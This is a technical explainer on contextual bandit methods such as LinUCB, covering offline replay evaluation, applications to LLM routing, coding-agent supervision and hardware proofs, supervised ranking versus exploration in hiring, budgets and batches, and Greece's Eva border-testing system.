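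The follow-up also compared replay with live traffic. For a rule that did not learn from its own choices, replayed and live click rates were very close on each of ten days. For three learning algorithms, which did not include LinUCB, editorial rules missing from the log affected the live results, so Li and colleagues compared the ratio of replayed to live clicks across algorithms. A slope of 1 between two algorithms' daily ratios would suggest that replay is off by the same factor for both. Compared with a model that ignored users, the slope was 1.019 for a model that grouped users by age and gender and 1.113 for one with finer user features. The second slope means that a replay comparison could be off by about a tenth, which is nearly as large as LinUCB's 12.5% gain.

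Replay may also have put LinUCB at a disadvantage. Nicol, Mary and Preux (2014) point out in *Improving offline evaluation of contextual bandit algorithms via bootstrapping techniques* that replay discards so many events that, with K articles, an algorithm learns from only about 1/K of the data it would get live. With 20 articles, one that stays online for a day provides only as much usable data as 72 minutes of live traffic. This hurts algorithms that learn slowly but have a good model, such as LinUCB, more than it hurts plain UCB. Nicol and colleagues think this is the most likely reason an algorithm without features, much like UCB, won a contest on Yahoo data. They propose drawing K times as many events as the log contains, with repeats, and adding a little noise to the features so that the algorithm doesn't overfit the repeated events.

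Companies still use replay. *When Offline Evaluation Misleads* (2026) describes a LinUCB test in which the arms are five push messages and 10% of the traffic gets a random message. The random traffic makes it possible to test other definitions of the reward later by replay.

When the log contains no random choices, a live test is the safer option. *Designing for the Next Click* (2026) reports one from an online shop, where LinUCB arranged the rows of products on a page. The test ran for almost two weeks on 30% of the traffic, half of which got a fixed order based on rules. LinUCB increased the click rate by 4.9% on the website and by less in the app. Website visitors were often new and not logged in, so the larger gain came where the algorithm had less information about people. This suggests that part of the gain came from a better order for everybody, which a bandit without features might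 also have found.

### Language models, test writing and hardware proofs

Three applications from 2026 use LinUCB to choose among six language models, three ways of supervising a coding agent, and seven proof strategies, respectively. Each application chooses repeatedly from the same few arms, which suits the disjoint version of LinUCB. None of the experiments includes a run with the same arms and features but α = 0, so they can't isolate the value of the exploration bonus.

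*Online Multi-LLM Selection via Contextual Bandits Under Unstructured Context Evolution* (Poon, Dai and colleagues, 2026) uses LinUCB to choose which language model should answer a question. The context is a 384-dimensional embedding of the question. If the answer is wrong, LinUCB chooses again, making up to four choices in total, and the next model sees the earlier attempts. Feedback comes from comparing each answer with a known correct one.

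Averaged over four sets of questions, LinUCB reached a correct answer 72.0% of the time, compared with 64.3% for MixLLM, an earlier bandit method. But LinUCB had more than one try per question and used an answer key to decide when to stop, while MixLLM had only one try. LinUCB's first choice was right 47.9% of the time, less often than always using Gemini 2.0 Flash (50.9%), so its advantage came from the extra tries and the answer key.

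Poon and colleagues also tested a variant that takes the models' costs into account and tries strong models early. They report that it was right on the first try 71.1% of the time, but this figure is hard to reconcile with the models' own scores. On problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, the variant's first choice was right 60.4% of the time. The six models scored between 1.7% and 20% on those problems, and their scores add up to 60%, so even a perfect selector could reach that total only if no two models ever solved the same problem.

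*SCATE* (Gu, Nashid and Mesbah, 2026) uses LinUCB to supervise coding agents, which are language models that edit and run software on their own. Agents that write tests for a program often stop after covering the easy parts. After each attempt, LinUCB chooses one of three arms: ask the agent to continue, ask it to continue with a tool that lists untested paths through the code, or stop. The context has seven entries, including the size and complexity of the code and the share of it that the tests already cover.

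The reward for continuing depends mainly on how much of the remaining code the new tests cover, and the cost in dollars is subtracted from it. An attempt that covers nothing new loses a further 0.5. Stopping has a known reward of 0 and gets no exploration bonus, like "skip" in a stream of candidates. For the first 20 Java classes, the supervisor chose at random between the two ways of continuing. It then used LinUCB on another 20 while α fell from 1.5 to 0.2, and kept α at 0.2 for the 80 test classes.

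With Gemini CLI as the agent, the supervised tests covered 82.8% of the lines of code, compared with 50.5% for a single unsupervised attempt, which is the 32.3-point improvement in the abstract. But the supervisor used 7.9 attempts on average, and asking the agent to continue eight times gave 77.3%, so the fairer estimate of the gain is 5.5 points. Some of that may come from a safeguard that restores the old tests whenever new ones fail or reduce coverage, unless the unsupervised agent had it too.

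Supervision cost $0.69 per class, compared with $0.80 for the eight plain attempts. Training cost $48.40, so the savings would pay for it only after about 465 classes, though the better tests may be worth the money sooner. With Claude Code, a stronger and more expensive agent, a single attempt already covered 84.3% of the lines. The supervisor learned to stop after 2.1 attempts on average, and coverage rose to 90.3%.

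*A-IC3* applies LinUCB to proofs that a hardware design can never reach an unsafe state. When the proof program finds a state that could lead to an unsafe one, it looks for a rule that excludes a whole set of similar states. If the rule excludes too few, the program has to repeat nearly the same work, but a rule that excludes too many may not hold in later steps of the proof. The seven arms are strategies that put different amounts of effort into finding a broader rule. The context describes the current state and the progress of the proof, and the reward depends on how much the rule could be simplified and how far through the proof it remained valid.

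On 914 problems with a one-hour limit on each, the program solved 653 with LinUCB and 603 with its standard settings. The two stronger baselines solved 627 and 629, so LinUCB led the better one by 24 problems, or 3.8%. The baselines did not include choosing randomly among the seven arms or using most of the arms alone. One of those strategies might have done as well without any learning.

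## How does bandit allocation differ from ranking by a supervised predictor?

Supervised ranking selects the candidates with the highest predicted outcomes, while a bandit also gives weight to the information an evaluation would provide. Both can use the same predictor and retrain it after every result. Exploration is worthwhile when a type of candidate that looks mediocre might be very good and many more candidates of that type are still to come. In the main study of real job applications, supervised ranking had a slightly higher estimated success rate than a bandit over 16 months, though the bandit probably learned nothing from most of its exploratory choices.

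### The same predictor with a different score

With α = 0, LinUCB is supervised ranking by ridge regression. In the example with three applicants, it would interview P, who had the highest predicted outcome, then update the coefficients and rank the others again.

Supervised ranking doesn't explore, even if it retrains after every interview, because it chooses candidates by their predicted success and not by how much it would learn from them. If the pool contained hundreds of salespeople like P, it would interview them one after another for as long as their estimated success rate stayed above zero. Each interview would update the estimate for sales, but the estimate for programming would stay at 0.

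A fair comparison retrains both methods. If a bandit that updates every week beats a predictor trained once two years ago, the gain may come entirely from the newer data.

### Selective labels

A weather forecaster finds out whether it rained no matter what she predicted, so she can give her best forecast every time and learn from her mistakes. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) calls this full information and attributes the trade-off between exploration and exploitation to limited feedback. An employer has only limited feedback, which leads to the selective labels problem, where the training data contain outcomes ("labels") only for previously selected candidates.

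When an employer sees outcomes only for the applicants it interviews, a problem known as selective labels, supervised ranking leaves underestimates in place much longer than overestimates. Suppose there are 50 types of applicant, each with a true success rate of 50%, and the employer interviews four people of each type. By chance, all four will fail for about three of the types. Supervised ranking then puts those types at the bottom, and as long as there are better-looking applicants to choose from, the employer never interviews more people of those types and the estimates stay too low. If a poor type does well by luck, the employer interviews more people of that type and the estimate falls.

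Testing the predictor's accuracy only on people the employer interviewed doesn't reveal the problem, because the predictor may be very accurate for them and badly wrong about everyone else.

*Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2024) describes two common ways that vendors of hiring software handle missing outcomes for applicants who weren't interviewed, both of which make the problem worse. One is to predict whether a recruiter would interview the applicant, which copies the recruiter's mistakes. The other is to record everyone without an interview as a failure. Each rejection then counts as further evidence against similar applicants, so the predictor becomes more confident that a type of applicant will fail even when nobody of that type has been interviewed.

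Past choices can also distort the outcomes themselves. *On Mitigating Affinity Bias through Bandits with Evolving Biased Feedback* (2025) models a company whose past hires join the hiring committee and bias its feedback about later applicants. In this model, a nearly optimal rule picks from each group in turn until there is enough information to drop one. Interviewing only the group that currently looks best would strengthen the bias.

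### Active learning has a different goal

Active learning also chooses which outcomes to reveal, but its aim is an accurate predictor, so the chosen candidates' success matters only as information. In the example with three applicants, supervised ranking would choose P, LinUCB with α = 1 chose R, and an active learner that went by width alone would choose Q, about whom the model knew least.

Reducing uncertainty and choosing the best applicants conflict when the information gained would not change the choice. If one type of applicant succeeds 60% of the time and another succeeds either 50% or 10% of the time, an active learner would want to find out which, but an employer would choose the 60% type either way.

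Active learning is the right approach if the predictor will later work without further evaluations. A hospital might pay specialists to read 500 scans to train a predictor that then sorts 100,000 others. The hospital should care about accuracy on the 100,000, and hardly at all about how many of the 500 show disease. When the value comes from what the evaluations themselves find, as with job interviews or border tests, a bandit's objective is closer to the real goal.

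Bandit algorithms can still use ideas from active learning. *A Contextual Bandit Bake-off* (Bietti, Agarwal and Langford, 2018) tested a version of ε-greedy that explores only actions that could plausibly be the best. It often improved on ordinary ε-greedy, though other exploration methods often beat it.

### When is one trial worth its cost?

Suppose an employer can choose between two types of applicant. Type A succeeds 60% of the time. She has never tried type B, which succeeds 90% of the time with probability 0.4 and otherwise only 10% of the time. B's expected success rate is therefore

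0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.42.

Supervised ranking always chooses A, because A's expected success rate is 0.60 and B's is 0.42. Retraining doesn't change this, because A's results provide no information about B. Yet there is a 40% chance that the employer is passing over people who succeed 90% of the time.

Now suppose she tries B once and then commits to whichever type looks better:

1. The trial costs 0.60 − 0.42 = 0.18 successes, on average.
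2. With probability 0.42 it succeeds. The chance that B is the good kind rises from 0.4 to 0.36/0.42 = 0.857, and B's expected success rate rises to 0.786. She commits to B.
3. With probability 0.58 it fails. B's expected success rate falls to 0.155, and she returns to A.
4. Each later evaluation then succeeds with probability 0.42 × 0.786 + 0.58 × 0.60 = 0.678, which is 0.078 more than with A alone.

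With a budget of N evaluations, the expected gain from exploring is 0.078(N − 1) − 0.18 successes. This is −0.024 for N = 3 and +0.054 for N = 4, so exploring helps when the budget is at least four evaluations. With a budget of 100, it adds about 7.5 successes to the 60 that supervised ranking would get.

If B succeeds once and then fails, the two results cancel out, and the employer can go back to A. But trying B still isn't worthwhile with a budget of three. The best plan that starts with B yields 1.792 successes on average, just below the 1.8 from choosing A three times.

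Besides the budget, the value of a trial depends on how many Bs are in the pool and on the initial probability that B is the good kind. The gain of 0.078 comes entirely from choosing more Bs after a success, so if the pool contains only two, the trial loses on average however many evaluations remain. If the initial probability were 0.1 instead of 0.4, one success would raise B's expected rate only to 0.50, so a single trial could never change the employer's choice. A longer series of trials might still be worthwhile with a large budget. In practice nobody knows this probability exactly, which is one reason to use a rule such as LinUCB instead of calculating the expected gain.

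### A test on 88,666 job applications

Li, Raymond and Bergman compared the two approaches on 88,666 applications that a Fortune 500 company received between January 2016 and April 2019. The jobs were in consulting, financial analysis and data science. Recruiters rejected about 95% of applicants based on an online form, and about one interview in ten led to a hire. Interviews were the evaluations to be rationed, because they took skilled employees away from other work. The outcome was 1 if the applicant received and accepted an offer, and 0 otherwise.

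Both algorithms started with the same predictor, a logistic regression with a penalty that sets the coefficients of unhelpful features to zero. It learned from the 2,617 people whom the company had interviewed before 2018. The algorithms then chose among the 39,947 people who applied from January 2018 onwards, using these scores:

- supervised ranking: p̂(x);
- UCB: p̂(x) + α√( (x − x̄)'V⁻¹(x − x̄) ), with α = 1.96.

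Here p̂(x) is the predicted probability of a hire, x̄ is the average feature vector, and V is the sum of (x − x̄)(x − x̄)' over the training data. The bonus is the same as LinUCB's, except that the features are centered on their average and there is no ridge penalty. The method follows UCB-GLM, except that UCB-GLM adds its bonus to the log-odds instead of the probability. Each algorithm selected as many people as the recruiters had interviewed, about 6 of every 100 applicants, and was retrained after every 100.

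Li, Raymond and Bergman set α to 1.96 to get the upper end of a 95% confidence interval, but the formula doesn't adjust for how noisy the outcomes are. With a hire rate of 10%, outcomes have a standard deviation of 0.3, so a bonus of 1.96 widths is roughly 6.5 standard errors. The bandit therefore explored much more than it would have with a 95% interval, and a smaller α might have given a higher yield.

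| | Recruiters | Supervised ranking | UCB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hires per 100 interviews (estimated for the algorithms) | 10 | 32 | 27 |
| Black or Hispanic share of interviews | 9.4% | 4.2% | 24.3% |
| Women's share of interviews | 34% | 41% | 38% |

Supervised ranking and UCB both did far better than the recruiters, so most of the improvement came from prediction rather than exploration. Exploration mainly changed who got an interview. About 13% of applicants were Black or Hispanic. Supervised ranking selected fewer of them for interviews than the recruiters did, and UCB selected many more.

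UCB gives a bonus for any features that are rare in the training data. Black and Hispanic applicants received slightly larger bonuses on average, although UCB had no instruction to increase diversity. When Li, Raymond and Bergman removed race, ethnicity and gender from the features, the Black and Hispanic share of UCB's interviews fell to 14%. UCB's effect on diversity could be smaller or reversed in a company with different past data. It would also fade over time if the new interviews went badly, because the bonuses shrink as data accumulate.

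### Three ways to handle the missing outcomes

The recruiters' 10% yield was observed, but the other two yields are estimates, because the company never interviewed many of the people the algorithms chose. Li, Raymond and Bergman dealt with these missing interview outcomes in three ways.

The first comparison covers only applicants who were interviewed, for whom no outcomes are missing. Those with higher scores from either supervised ranking or UCB were more likely to get and accept an offer. Scores from a model trained to imitate the recruiters' preferences were, if anything, slightly lower for the people the company hired. Where supervised ranking and the recruiter model disagreed about whom to select, the company hired 17–20% of the people supervised ranking preferred and 5–8% of those the recruiter model preferred. Where supervised ranking and UCB disagreed, they did about equally well,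 with UCB slightly ahead if anything. But this comparison leaves out everyone the recruiters rejected, and the recruiters may have been good at rejecting applicants who had no chance of being hired.

The figures of 32% and 27% come from reweighting the interviewed applicants to account for those who were rejected. For each interviewed person whom the algorithm would also have chosen, Li, Raymond and Bergman divided the outcome by the probability of an interview, as one can with Thompson sampling, except that they had to estimate this probability. The method also assumes that recruiters didn't act on useful information missing from the data. This is plausible because the recruiters never met the applicants and saw little beyond the standard form.

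A third method doesn't rely on that assumption. The company assigned applicants to recruiters at random, and some recruiters were much more lenient than others, so some people got an interview only because they were assigned a lenient one. Among these borderline applicants, those with high scores from either algorithm were more likely to be hired. Those with high UCB scores were also more likely to be Black or Hispanic, while those with high supervised scores were less likely to be. This is good evidence that the company could improve its borderline decisions by following either algorithm, but it doesn't show what would happen if an algorithm made all the decisions.

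The random assignment also provides a check on the reweighting. If recruiters had useful private information, the few people chosen by strict recruiters should have done better than the many chosen by lenient ones, but they did not.

The three methods together provide strong evidence that both algorithms beat the recruiters. The evidence that supervised ranking beat UCB is much weaker because it appears only in the reweighted estimates. When Li, Raymond and Bergman followed those estimates over time, they found no statistically significant difference between the two algorithms.

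### Why 16 months do not settle the long run

Exploration is expected to lower yield at first, even if it eventually helps, because its benefits come later. Over the 16 months, supervised ranking's estimated yield declined while UCB's was more stable, and by the end the two were almost identical. However, these trends are noisy and don't show that UCB would have gone on to achieve a higher yield.

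A more serious problem is that everyone UCB selected counted towards its estimated yield, but it could learn only from those whom the recruiters had also interviewed. If UCB selected 50 theatre majors and the recruiters had interviewed five of them, it would learn from only those five. Its uncertainty would stay high, so it would select more theatre majors in the next round. Supervised ranking had the same restriction, but it lost less because it didn't select people for the information they would provide. The recruiters interviewed only about 6% of applicants, so UCB probably learned nothing from most of its exploratory choices.

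There was also little left to discover, because the predictor started with more than 2,600 outcomes and there was no sign of a large change in applicants' quality. Li, Raymond and Bergman say that supervised ranking may do as well as UCB, or better, under such conditions.

To see what a live system might do, they ran simulations that kept the real applicants' features but generated new outcomes, so that every selected applicant had one. One group's chance of being hired rose steadily during 2018 until it reached 100%, while the other groups' chances stayed the same. They then used versions of the algorithms from various dates in 2018 to score the same applicants from early 2019.

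When Black applicants improved, UCB responded much sooner than supervised ranking. At first it selected more Black applicants than it would have based on its predictions alone, because their features were rare. Their good results then raised its predictions for Black applicants. For a while it selected fewer of them than it would have based on those predictions, because it was exploring other groups, but by the end it selected almost only Black applicants. Supervised ranking also adjusted eventually, but slowly, because it had selected so few Black applicants at first.

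The advantage was smaller for Hispanic applicants, whom supervised ranking already selected in greater numbers. When White or Asian applicants improved, supervised ranking's predictions rose quickly because it was already interviewing many of them. UCB's predictions also rose quickly, but its bonuses for rarer groups delayed its shift toward selecting them. When Black or Hispanic applicants became worse, UCB selected fewer of them but still used some interviews to check their quality.

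A rise to a 100% hire rate within a year is far larger than any change an employer is likely to see, so the simulations show when exploration helps but not how often such changes occur. If the five-point difference in yield was real, UCB produced about 114 fewer hires over 2,275 interviews. If it later had a two-point advantage, it would need about 5,700 more interviews to make up the loss, which would take more than three years at the same rate.

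### When varied contexts do the exploring

Exploration is unnecessary if ordinary choices already produce varied data. Bastani, Bayati and Khosravi (2017), in *Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits*, prove this for a greedy algorithm with two arms, each with its own linear coefficients. The algorithm always chooses the arm with the higher predicted reward and then updates that arm's coefficients. The contexts must come independently from a fixed distribution and satisfy a condition called covariate diversity: there is a λ₀ > 0 such that, for every vector u,

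the smallest eigenvalue of E[ xx' · 1{x'u ≥ 0} ] is at least λ₀.

The term 1{x'u ≥ 0} equals 1 when x'u is at least 0, and 0 otherwise. Any pair of estimates divides the contexts into two parts, one for each arm. The condition requires both parts to contain enough variety to estimate every coefficient, however wrong the current estimates are. The proof then has three main steps:

1. Let u be the difference between the two arms' estimated coefficients. The condition implies that each arm has at least a fixed probability of being chosen in every round.
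2. The data for each arm therefore grow in every direction in proportion to t, the number of rounds, and the errors in the coefficients shrink like 1/√t.
3. The algorithm now makes mistakes only when the two arms' expected rewards are within about 1/√t of each other. If such contexts are rare enough, this happens in about 1/√t of rounds and loses at most about 1/√t each time. The expected loss in round t is thus of order 1/t, and the total is of order ln T.

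The condition holds for many symmetric distributions, such as features that are independently +1 or −1. It fails if any feature is a constant 1, because the estimates can then make one arm look worse for everybody, and the algorithm never tries that arm again, as happened with type B.

A linear model of success rates can't satisfy the condition. If x'θ\* is positive for every candidate, then no candidate has x'u ≥ 0 when u = −θ\*. The theorem therefore doesn't justify greedy choice for an employer who uses such a model, though greedy choice may still work well in practice.

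Other theorems assume different forms of diversity. *Greedy Algorithm almost Dominates in Smoothed Contextual Bandits* (2020) proves that, under its diversity conditions, greedy choice almost matches the best possible regret rate on the same problem, averaged over a prior. According to *Demystifying Online Clustering of Bandits* (2025), earlier papers showed that LinUCB also benefits, and that its regret stops growing under some diversity conditions. Varied contexts therefore make the choice between greedy and LinUCB less important, but don't necessarily make greedy better.

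Without such variety, greedy choice is risky. *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (2025) characterises when greedy choice eventually succeeds for any finite set of possible reward functions. Failure is common in problems without contexts, even when the arms' rewards are related in a known way, while both success and failure are common in problems with contexts.

### Greedy choice in experiments

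Bastani, Bayati and Khosravi also propose a compromise called Greedy-First. It starts by choosing greedily and tracks the smallest eigenvalue of each arm's data matrix. If an eigenvalue grows too slowly, the algorithm has too little varied data on that arm and switches to a method that explores.

In 1,000 simulated problems with two arms, three features and 10,000 rounds, greedy choice had the lowest regret when the contexts were diverse, and Greedy-First never switched to exploration. When a constant feature was added, greedy choice did very badly on average and Greedy-First did best, though it switched in only 69 of the 1,000 runs, or 139 when the algorithms had less information about the problem. Greedy choice still usually worked with the constant feature, but its occasional failures led to very high regret.

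Results on four medical datasets were also mixed. Greedy choice and Greedy-First did best on two. On a third, about fetal heart monitoring, greedy choice got stuck on poor choices and Greedy-First did best. The fourth concerned doses of the blood thinner warfarin, where a high dose was right for very few patients. Greedy choice never selected the high dose and still made the fewest errors, because there were so few of these patients that learning to identify them would have caused more errors than it prevented. Counting errors is a poor measure if a wrong dose harms these patients more than others, and Bastani, Bayati and Khosravi note that greedy choice would do badly if the reward reflected that difference.

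Bietti and colleagues ran a much larger comparison, on 525 classification datasets and a few others. The algorithm received an item's features, chose a class and was told only whether that class was correct. RegCB, the closest method to LinUCB, chooses optimistically and includes LinUCB as a special case. Cover-NU trains several decision rules in a way that favors disagreement among them, then chooses among their recommendations.

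The table counts the datasets on which one method did significantly better than another, minus those on which it did significantly worse.

| Settings and rewards | RegCB against greedy | Cover-NU against greedy | Greedy against ε-greedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly fixed; right = 1, wrong = 0 | +7 | −10 | +54 |
| Mostly fixed; right = 0, wrong = −1 | +64 | +17 | +52 |
| Tuned for each dataset; right = 1, wrong = 0 | +30 | +93 | +58 |
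| Tuned for each dataset; right = 0, wrong = −1 | +124 | +150 | +5 |

The first two rows cover 330 datasets and the last two cover 530. In the first row, greedy choice was almost as good as RegCB. It fell behind when Bietti and colleagues subtracted 1 from every reward, even though this doesn't change which choice is best. It also fell behind when they tuned every method for each dataset, perhaps because greedy choice has fewer settings to tune. Nobody can tune a method this way on a real budget, so the first two rows are the better guide.

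Greedy choice consistently beat ε-greedy, so random exploration was usually wasteful. Of the 525 datasets, 364 had at most 1,000 items, so the results are relevant to modest budgets. But none of the datasets had an option like "skip", which returns no information. A wrong answer lowered the prediction for the chosen class, which made the algorithm more likely to try another one. Skipping a good applicant gives no such signal, so greedy choice is likely to do worse in a stream of candidates than it did here. The tests also didn't include changes over time, which are one of the main reasons to explore.

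ε-greedy made worse choices than greedy choice or RegCB, but its records gave much better estimates of how a different rule would have done.

### Choosing between them

Supervised ranking is the better choice when few evaluations remain, when the existing data already cover every common type of candidate, or when even an optimistic estimate for unfamiliar types is below the predictions for familiar ones. In each case, a new result is unlikely to change enough later decisions to justify the evaluation. Varied candidates also favor ranking, because the employer then learns about most features without deliberately exploring.

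The case for a bandit is strong when past decisions excluded a type of candidate that might be very good and will keep appearing. It is even stronger if success rates change over time, since a type that was rightly rejected last year may be worth trying again. The features must also let the predictor apply what it learns from one candidate to later ones.

An employer who can't tell which case she is in can fill most interviews by ranking and a few at random, recording the probability of each choice. If ranking leads to a hire in 30% of interviews and random choice in 10%, filling 10 of 200 interviews at random means two fewer hires on average. She won't learn much about a rare type from ten interviews, but repeating this over several years would show whether the predictor is systematically wrong about the people it rejects.

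## What changes with a hard budget, unequal costs, batches and delayed results?

Standard LinUCB treats every evaluation as equally expensive and waits for each result before choosing again. When costs differ, a bandit algorithm can set a price per unit of budget and subtract each candidate's cost, multiplied by that price, from its score. When many evaluations must start before any results arrive, the algorithm can reduce the confidence widths as soon as it chooses a candidate, because the widths don't depend on outcomes. Greece's border testing system, Eva, used a version of this early width update to allocate thousands of tests a day, but it handled its budgets with a simpler rule than a price.

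### Why the best plan may be a mixture

Suppose 100 people will apply for jobs one after another, and an employer has 50 hours for interviews. A full interview takes an hour and leads to a hire 60% of the time. A short call takes 12 minutes and leads to a hire 20% of the time. LinUCB would end up choosing full interviews because they have the higher reward, so the hours would run out after 50 applicants, with 30 hires on average. Calling everyone would use only 20 hours and lead to 20 hires. The best plan averages 37.5 full interviews and 62.5 calls, which uses all 50 hours and leads to 35 hires.

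Badanidiyuru, Kleinberg and Slivkins (2013), in *Bandits with Knapsacks*, named this kind of problem after the puzzle of packing the most valuable items into a bag of limited size. Each arm yields a reward and uses one or more resources, and the algorithm has to learn each arm's average reward and resource use. The process stops when any resource runs out. Rounds count as a resource too, and one arm, like "skip", uses nothing except a round. A mixture of arms can be much better than any single arm, so they measure regret against the best plan for someone who knew all the averages.

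Subtracting a penalty for each hour used leads to the right mixture of full interviews and calls. Let λ be the penalty per hour, measured in hires. (This λ is unrelated to the ridge parameter, which stays at 1.) At λ = 0.5, a full interview is worth 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1 and a call is worth 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, so the two are equally good. If λ is lower, the full interview is always better and the hours run out early. If λ is slightly higher, the call is always better and hours are left over.

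In a stream of candidates, the rule is to evaluate each one whose optimistic reward exceeds λ times its cost, so λ sets the threshold between evaluating and skipping. In a pool with no limit on rounds, the equivalent is to rank candidates by score per unit of cost. Suppose P and Q from the earlier example each need a one-hour interview, while R, who has both kinds of experience, needs a three-hour panel. At α = 1, the scores per hour are 1.047 for P, 1.000 for Q and 0.401 for R, so R drops from first place to last.

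### Learning the price along the way

The right price depends on success rates that nobody knows at the start. Agrawal and Devanur (2015), in *Linear Contextual Bandits with Knapsacks*, extend LinUCB's linear model to learn the price and the rewards together. With one resource, a budget B and T rounds, their algorithm works as follows:

1. Fit two ridge regressions with the same matrix A, one for rewards and one for costs.
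2. For each option, add α widths to the predicted reward and subtract α widths from the predicted cost.
3. Choose the option with the highest value of optimistic reward minus λ times optimistic cost, or skip if every value is negative.
4. Observe the reward and the cost, and update both regressions.
5. Raise λ if the cost was above B/T, and lower it if the cost was below B/T.
6. Stop after T rounds or when the budget runs out.

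Since both adjustments in step 2 use the same width, the score in step 3 equals

predicted reward − λ × predicted cost + (1 + λ)α√(x'A⁻¹x).

Unknown costs therefore increase the exploration bonus. If the employer knows how long each interview will take, the extra part of the bonus disappears.

A simple version of step 5 replaces λ with the larger of 0 and λ + η(cost − B/T), where η is a small step size. With 200 hours for 1,000 applicants, B/T is 0.2. If η is 0.05, a one-hour interview raises λ by 0.04 and a skipped applicant lowers it by 0.01. These changes cancel out when one applicant in five gets an interview, the rate the budget allows. Agrawal and Devanur use a different update that can also balance several resources, and they cap λ at Z.

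The target of B/T per round makes sense only if the employer knows roughly how many people will apply and if early and late applicants are similar. If the strongest applicants come in the last month, a steady pace uses too much of the budget before they arrive. The price also doesn't shrink the exploration bonus as the budget runs out, so the algorithm, like ordinary LinUCB, may use its last hour to learn something it can no longer apply.

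### How large the budget has to be

Let OPT be the expected reward of the best plan and d the number of features. Agrawal and Devanur prove that, with high probability and ignoring logarithms, regret is at most of order

(OPT/B + 1) × d√T, provided that B > dT^(3/4).

For six features and 10,000 rounds, the condition requires a budget of more than 6,000. If each evaluation costs 1, the employer must be able to evaluate over 60% of the candidates. With a budget that covers only 17% of them, the condition holds only if there are at least about 1.6 million rounds. Even when the condition holds, the bound may be too loose to be useful. For 10,000 rounds, it is at least 6,400 with the logarithms included, before applying an unspecified constant, but a budget of 6,000 can't produce more than 6,000 successes.

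The condition on B comes from estimating the maximum price Z, which must be close to the reward that the best plan earns per unit of budget. The algorithm estimates Z in its first √T rounds by always picking the option with the largest width. Scaled up to all T rounds, the estimate's error is of order dT^(3/4), and B must be larger than that. *Contextual Bandits with Knapsacks for a Conversion Model* (2022) avoids Z and slightly relaxes the condition, but only for a finite set of contexts.

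Chzhen, Giraud and Li (2023), in *Small Total-Cost Constraints in Contextual Bandits with Knapsacks, with Application to Fairness*, use a price update like the simple one above to reduce the required budget to order √T, ignoring logarithmic factors. For 10,000 rounds, √T is 100 and T^(3/4) is 1,000. They wanted to keep average costs equal between groups of people. Chance alone produces differences of order √T in total costs, so a much larger budget would also allow differences that aren't due to chance.

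Small budgets remain hard for any method. For K arms without features and a budget of B, Badanidiyuru and colleagues prove that worst-case regret is at least of order √(K × OPT) + OPT × √(K/B), or OPT if that is smaller. With 20 arms and a budget of 200, the second term alone is 32% of OPT. In the problem they construct for the proof, every arm has a reward of 1 and one arm uses slightly less of the budget than the others, so learning the costs can be as hard as learning the rewards. If every one-off candidate is a separate arm, K is larger than B and the bound doesn't rule out losing all of OPT. Candidates therefore need shared features, just as they do without a budget.

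### Filling a batch without near-duplicates

An employer who has to send all of this week's invitations on Monday can't wait for the first result. Inviting the applicants with the highest LinUCB scores tends to select near-duplicates, because similar applicants have similar scores. Suppose the pool contains P, Q, R and a fourth applicant with exactly R's features. At α = 1, R and the fourth applicant both score 1.204, so with two invitations the employer would interview both.

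Interviewing R will reduce the uncertainty about the copy whatever the result, so the algorithm can mark R as pending by adding R's xx' to A as soon as it chooses R.

| Applicant | Predicted outcome | Score before choosing R | Score with R pending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of R | 0.36 | **1.204** | 1.005 |
| P | 0.60 | 1.047 | **1.038** |
| Q | 0 | 1.000 | 0.791 |

P now takes the second place. The employer would still learn more from the copy than from P, but no longer enough to make up for the copy's lower prediction.

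The difference grows with batch size. Suppose the employer has ten invitations and ten applicants each like P, Q and R. With plain ranking, the employer invites ten people like R and can expect 3.6 successes, according to the current predictions. If the algorithm updates A after each choice, the employer invites seven people like P and three like R and can expect 5.3 successes.

The predictions have to stay the same until results arrive. If the algorithm recomputed θ̂ = A⁻¹b with the new A and the old b, it would treat every pending interview as a failure. It can either keep the old θ̂ or add x times the predicted outcome to b, which leaves θ̂ unchanged.

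Desautels, Krause and Burdick (2012), in *Parallelizing Exploration–Exploitation Tradeoffs with Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization*, use this method with Gaussian processes and call the algorithm GP-BUCB. It adds a multiple of the width to the prediction. They point out that this makes the algorithm overconfident, because the width already accounts for pending evaluations while the prediction uses only the results so far.

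They compensate by enlarging the multiple, α. They prove that pending evaluations can shrink a width by at most a factor of eᴵ, where I is the information those evaluations will provide. In the example with ten invitations, this factor reaches 2.4 by the tenth choice. The employer might have to multiply α by that much to keep a margin of error valid throughout the batch, which would restore some of the exploration that the updates removed.

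For many common kernels, the regret bound of GP-BUCB is only a constant factor above that of one-at-a-time selection, as long as the batch size grows no faster than a power of ln T. The same holds when results are delayed and each choice is made without the most recent ones. Desautels and colleagues also showed that the algorithm can save computation in a large pool by recomputing only the top candidate's width and choosing that candidate if it still comes first. This works because widths never increase, so an old width is an upper limit on the current one.

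Another batch method, GP-UCB-PE, combines UCB choices with pure exploration. *Parallel Gaussian Process Optimization with Upper Confidence Bound and Pure Exploration* (Contal, Buffoni and colleagues, 2013) proves that batches of k improve the regret bound by a factor of order √k if a whole batch costs as much as a single evaluation. That assumption suits a laboratory that can run many experiments at once. If the budget counts every evaluation, the improvement doesn't apply, and pure exploration could be expensive. For example, with R already in the batch, it would add Q, who has the largest width and a predicted outcome of 0.

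### Eva's design

Eva ran at all 40 points of entry to Greece from August to November 2020. Bastani, Drakopoulos and colleagues explain in *Interpretable Operations Research for High-Stakes Decisions* that laboratories took 24 to 48 hours to return results, and that some remote ports had no reliable internet. Eva therefore had to choose each day's tests in the morning, before thousands of earlier results had come back.

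Eva sorted travellers into types instead of fitting one linear model. It started with one type per country. Every week, it ran a regression on the last 14 days of results and created separate types for regions that seemed riskier than the rest of their country. Age and gender never improved the predictions. According to Bastani, Drakopoulos and colleagues, in *Efficient and Targeted COVID-19 Border Testing via Reinforcement Learning*, the likely reason is that one person filled in the form for a whole household.

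Only about 2 in 1,000 travellers tested positive, so a country's raw positive rate was nearly useless. Its typical error was at least 1.8 percentage points, nine times the typical infection rate. Eva reduced the error by combining each traveller type's own results with the average for countries under the same entry rules. For example, if that average is 0.2% and counts as much as 200 tests, a type with one positive result in 50 tests gets an estimate of (1 + 0.4)/250 = 0.56%, compared with its raw rate of 2%.

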